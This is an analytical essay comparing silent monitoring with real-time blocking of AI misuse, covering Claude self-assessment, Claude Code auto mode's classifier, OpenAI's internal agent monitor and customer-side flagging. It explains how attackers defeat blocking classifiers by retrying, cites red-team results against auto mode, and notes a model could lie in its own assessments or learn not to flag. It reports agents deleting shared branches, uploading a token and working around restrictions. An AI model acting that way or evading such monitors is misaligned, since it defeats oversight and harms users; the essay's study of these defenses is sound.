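Zhang and colleagues report that, at a 1% false-positive rate on Fable 5, self-assessment catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which can also make mistakes. A harmful conversation that both miss doesn't count against self-assessment, and one that only self-assessment catches presumably counts as a false positive.

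That second case has happened with other classifiers, at least. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), one investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate scams that win victims' trust before stealing their money. Self-assessment has also flagged agents that took actions their users hadn't authorised.

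The first case also shows a drawback of silent monitoring, since the customer had time to commit more than 100,000 violations. But Claude may have refused many of those requests. The classifiers already running had also missed the pattern, so blocking on their scores wouldn't have stopped it.

### From flags to accounts

Even a 1% false-positive rate produces too many false flags to review individually. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's system therefore groups the flags by organisation every night and sends the safety team any account with several high-priority flags in one day.

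The priority score matters because organisations vary so much in size. A business with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 100 false flags from them, so a team that looked only at the number of flags would mostly find its biggest customers.

Grouping doesn't help much with penetration testers, who may set off a classifier with nearly every request. For them, Anthropic can add a note to the assessment instruction, for example that a customer has permission to look for flaws in a particular piece of software. Claude then stops flagging work on that target but continues to flag attacks on others. A mistake in the note only adds or removes a flag when the classifier is silent, but if a blocking classifier used the same information, the mistake would let an attack through or stop legitimate work.

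### Training the assessment

Claude learns to write these assessments from a teacher, Claude Mythos Preview, which applies Anthropic's full safety rules to example conversations. The first stage trains Claude to imitate the teacher's assessments and ignores the rest of the conversation, so Claude doesn't also learn to imitate the harmful requests or the answers to them.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. Claude earns reward for using the right format, correctly marking whether the conversation is harmful, choosing the right category and subcategory of harm, and recording whether it refused. It also earns more reward the closer its priority score is to the teacher's.

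Claude seems to generalize beyond its training examples. When Anthropic left all cyberattacks or all financial fraud out of the training data, self-assessment still caught nearly as many cases of the omitted kind as it did when they were included. For fraud, the catch rate stayed above 80%. This generalization is useful for finding new forms of misuse that existing training data doesn't cover.

Self-assessment works much better in larger models. In a comparison of four sizes, the smallest model caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. The 96% is higher than Fable 5's 78%, presumably because the test cases or the labels differed. A company that serves a small model would probably need a separate monitor, even though self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation. It adds so little because Claude has already processed the conversation and writes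 only about ten more tokens.

The teacher also limits the student. If Mythos Preview fails to recognise some kind of harm, Claude is likely to miss it too.

A more serious limit is that Claude reports on itself. If a future model learns to deceive users in its answers, it could also lie in its assessments. This is less of a problem for detecting misuse by people, because the model has no obvious reason to protect a stranger who is writing ransomware. So a company could rely on self-assessment to find misuse and still want a different model to watch for misbehaviour by Claude.

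Anthropic would also have to be careful about using the assessments in training. The same model writes both the answer and the assessment, so if a flag lowered the reward, the model could avoid the penalty by learning not to flag. That would be easier than any of the ways to avoid a penalty in the earlier experiments with outside detectors.

### Why self-assessment doesn't block

Anthropic also tested self-assessment as a real-time block, and it did badly. According to 凤凰网, attackers succeeded 79% of the time without it and 54% with it, so it would have blocked only about a third of the attacks that otherwise succeeded.

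The reported explanation is that attackers learn immediately from a block which request went too far, so they can keep changing it until something works. As the earlier arithmetic showed, such retries can defeat even a classifier with a high catch rate on individual conversations.

But those two figures alone aren't enough to establish that feedback caused the weakness. A prompt that persuades Claude to give a harmful answer might also persuade it to give the conversation a low score, and then self-assessment would miss the attack even if nobody ever saw a block. Moving a classifier offline helps only against attackers who would have learned from its blocks. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic could compare how many attacks self-assessment catches on an attacker's first try with how many it catches after the attacker has seen several blocks. If it misses about half of them on the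 first try, hiding the results from attackers won't help much.

Blocking with self-assessment would also delay answers. Claude writes the assessment after the answer, so a chat service would have to hold back the whole answer until the assessment was finished, whereas users normally see an answer as Claude writes it.

Fable 5 still has separate blocking classifiers, which Anthropic set with a larger safety margin than on earlier models. An attacker can learn from those blocks, but learns nothing directly about the self-assessment. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has also helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. If Anthropic does this by training those classifiers on the cases they missed, they should catch more. But they will also become more like self-assessment, so each will add less to what the other catches.

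### Auto mode, where the classifier has to block

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, replaces the prompts that ask users to approve each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists actions that AI agents had taken inside the company without proper permission. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token, which works like a password, to an internal computer cluster. Some deletions can't be undone, so auto mode's classifier has to act before the command runs.

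Fixed rules first allow actions that can do little damage, such as reading and searching files. They also allow edits to files inside the project, because the user can review those edits later. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch.

The classifier has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block if in doubt. The second runs only if the first decides to block, and it reviews the same material and reasons in writing before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on real actions by its employees' agents, a small set of real "overeager" actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere.

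| | Harmless actions blocked (out of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (out of 52) | Data leaks missed (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%.

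The difference between the two rows could be useful for monitoring. About 10% of the overeager actions triggered the first stage but went ahead because the second stage cleared them. A list of blocked actions would omit these, but Anthropic could record them with almost no extra work. The record would also include about 8% of all harmless actions, so Anthropic would need another way to tell the two apart.

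In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A classifier that checked only for dangerous commands would avoid this mistake, but it would also block users who did want the history overwritten.

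The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not what the agent writes about them or what it reads in files and on websites. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and prevents instructions planted in files or websites from reaching the classifier. When Anthropic added the missing material, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Showing it only the agent's actions gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

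Anthropic treats the blocking classifier as a complement to monitoring a model's reasoning. The classifier can catch a dangerous command even if the model hides its intentions. But only a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch a bad intention revealed there when the commands look harmless.

Some detections in auto mode lead only to a warning. A separate probe checks files, web pages and other material for planted instructions before the agent reads them. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning and lets the agent continue. When an agent hands part of a task to a second agent, the classifier can block the handover, but when the results come back it only attaches a warning. A false alarm at that point adds an unnecessary warning, whereas a block could discard hours of finished work.

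### What happens after auto mode blocks something

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the work, not to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or shuts down if no user is present.

This arrangement makes false alarms tolerable. At a 0.4% false-positive rate, an agent that takes 500 checked actions would be wrongly blocked about twice. If each wrong block ended the session, long tasks would be impractical, but here the agent usually finds another way. But an agent determined to do harm also gets more than one try, with an explanation after each block. *Red-Teaming Auto Mode* (Remedios, Storf and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode and Guardian, a similar classifier in OpenAI's Codex coding tool, failed to block more than 55% of attacks by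 a persistent adversarial agent.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts that auto mode replaces. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89% of these commands, while only 13.6% of the testers refused them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 prompts.

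The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. But a similar decline over a session also happens with other alarms that are nearly always false. Silent monitoring could have the same problem because a person usually reviews the flags, and a reviewer who sees mostly harmless conversations might approve them just as automatically.

Anthropic also used a separate safety system to check auto mode in ordinary use. A model rated the harm in sessions that this system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. A second detector made this check possible, because auto mode's record of its own blocks doesn't include the harm it missed. But these percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety system flagged auto mode sessions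 more often for trivial reasons, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode prevented nothing.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past auto mode, and Anthropic used them to improve it. Apollo then tested the updated version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the earlier version would have missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version would have caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

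Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real use, because the attacks were synthetic and deliberately difficult. The choice of attacks can change such a figure greatly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) stresses that nobody yet has a good way to show that synthetic attacks resemble real ones. It cites Google's safety report for Gemini 4 and reports from other developers as examples of testing monitors on synthetic attacks. Google DeepMind's cascade for cyberattack requests would face the same difficulty whether its scores triggered blocks or flags.

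A third test shows how easily a classifier can get too much credit. Trajectory Labs tried 720 attacks with planted instructions on each of three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even with auto mode's safeguards switched off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. The models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch.

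### Monitoring agents inside the companies

OpenAI checks the coding agents its employees use mainly after they have acted. In March 2026 it said that its most capable model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, was monitoring 99.9% of these agents' traffic. The monitor read everything the agent had seen and done, including its reasoning, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. It had found agents working around restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet, but no deliberate sabotage.

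Auto mode's classifier gets far less to read than OpenAI's monitor, which has time to read a long session in full and can use the agent's reasoning as evidence of intent. But the agent's account of its own work could mislead the monitor. Even a 30-minute response may also be too slow if the agent can do the harm within a few messages.

GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's monitor, may be watching other copies of itself, which creates a weakness similar to that of self-assessment. A model that would hide something in its own session might also overlook it in another. OpenAI says it runs several monitors on each session, including older models, but it prefers to rely mainly on its strongest models. Most of the misbehaviour it sees comes from agents that are too eager to finish a task, and catching that depends more on the monitor's skill than on its independence.

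OpenAI uses separate classifiers to block and detect unsafe behaviour by coding agents. Guardian blocks actions in Codex, while the internal monitor reviews sessions later and reports to OpenAI's staff.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also separates the two jobs when it describes how the company oversees its own use of Claude. One part of an appendix covers "asynchronous monitoring", which includes automated monitoring of everyday use, training and evaluations. Another covers "blocking interventions", which include blocking classifiers as well as protection for the model's weights, reviews of proposed code changes, and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what an agent can reach).

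Some of these interventions don't need a score. A sandbox without an internet connection stops every upload, harmless or not, so no one has to choose a threshold and an agent can't learn to get uploads through by making them look more innocent. However, the sandbox records nothing about the agent's intentions unless Anthropic logs the failed attempts. The report also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, which is consistent with the earlier calculation of losses.

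### When one switch controls both

The August report also disclosed a failure in which blocking and logging were turned off together. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a single Anthropic setting, meant only for internal use, disabled both. As a result, when a classifier flagged a conversation, no record of the flag reached a reviewer.

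Turning off the blocks could have been reasonable for some of this work, since safety testers sometimes need to see a model's unfiltered answers. There was no such benefit to turning off the record as well, which left traffic with less protection than usual unrecorded. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its contractors and used this access.

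Anthropic could investigate later only because it still had the original conversations. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to search them for harmful biology and got 1,197 high-risk flags. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

A second classifier wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because the same setting could have disabled it too and left Anthropic with no record. A single classifier would have been enough if its scores had gone to a log that the setting couldn't turn off. The failure was in how Anthropic connected the classifier's output to its responses, which is a reason to separate those connections even if one classifier does both jobs.

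### Sending the flags to the customer

Monitoring across conversations requires storing them, and many businesses object to that. Banks, hospitals and law firms often have strict rules about who may read their data. Anthropic's 30-day retention policy for its most powerful models made them difficult for some of these organisations to use.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that flags possible misuse without changing the model's behaviour or adding any blocks. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen passwords. They send any flags directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. The customer can store the conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.

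Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system entered public beta in November. It supplements older checks that look at one request at a time and can miss an attack spread over many sessions. In one such attack, which Anthropic reported in September, an AI agent targeted about 50 organisations and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Each flag produces a "Safety Case" that contains none of the prompts or answers, but the customer's security team can look those up in its own storage.

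For some threats, the customer is the right party to alert. If a thief uses a bank's stolen credentials to run an attack through Claude, the bank will want to know and can cancel the credentials. The bank can also tell whether an agent had permission to open an internal database, which Anthropic often couldn't.

The arrangement works much less well if the customer is the one misusing the model. A company secretly developing malware would receive a notice that Anthropic's system had detected it, which would give it the same kind of feedback as a visible block without stopping anything. Anthropic offers the system only to eligible organisations, and choosing them carefully reduces this risk.

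Anthropic may also find it harder to measure its classifier's accuracy if the customer's staff review the flags. Anthropic's own staff learn which flags were wrong when they review them, but the customer's staff would have to report back. A bank, for example, may not want to explain why it investigated an employee.

OpenAI is testing a different arrangement for businesses that don't want it to keep their data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its existing checks for these customers assess each interaction separately, while its new Private Safety Processing looks for patterns across several. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would receive a narrowly defined safety signal. That could alert OpenAI to a customer misusing its models, but OpenAI would have much less evidence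 to judge whether the signal was correct.

### Testing the division itself

None of these figures compares one shared classifier with two separate ones. The real-time test of self-assessment comes closest, but it compares using self-assessment to block with not using it to block. It doesn't show what Anthropic would gain or lose by also using one of its existing blocking classifiers as the monitor.

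A company could test whether the same classifier should both detect and block by randomly dividing accounts into three groups. In the first, one classifier would block requests, and the blocks would be the only record. The second would use the same classifier but also silently flag requests that score above a lower threshold. The third would have a blocking classifier and a separately built monitor. To make the comparison fair, the single classifier in the first two groups should get as much computation as the blocking classifier and monitor combined, and all three groups should have the same rate of wrong blocks. Reviewers should also receive the same number of flags from the second and third groups.

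After a few months, people would label a random sample of the conversations that got through in each group. The company would compare how much harm had got past the classifiers and how quickly it had found the accounts responsible. For rare harms, it would have to add staged attacks. Jailbreaks that attackers discovered in one group would also soon spread to the others, blurring the differences between the groups.
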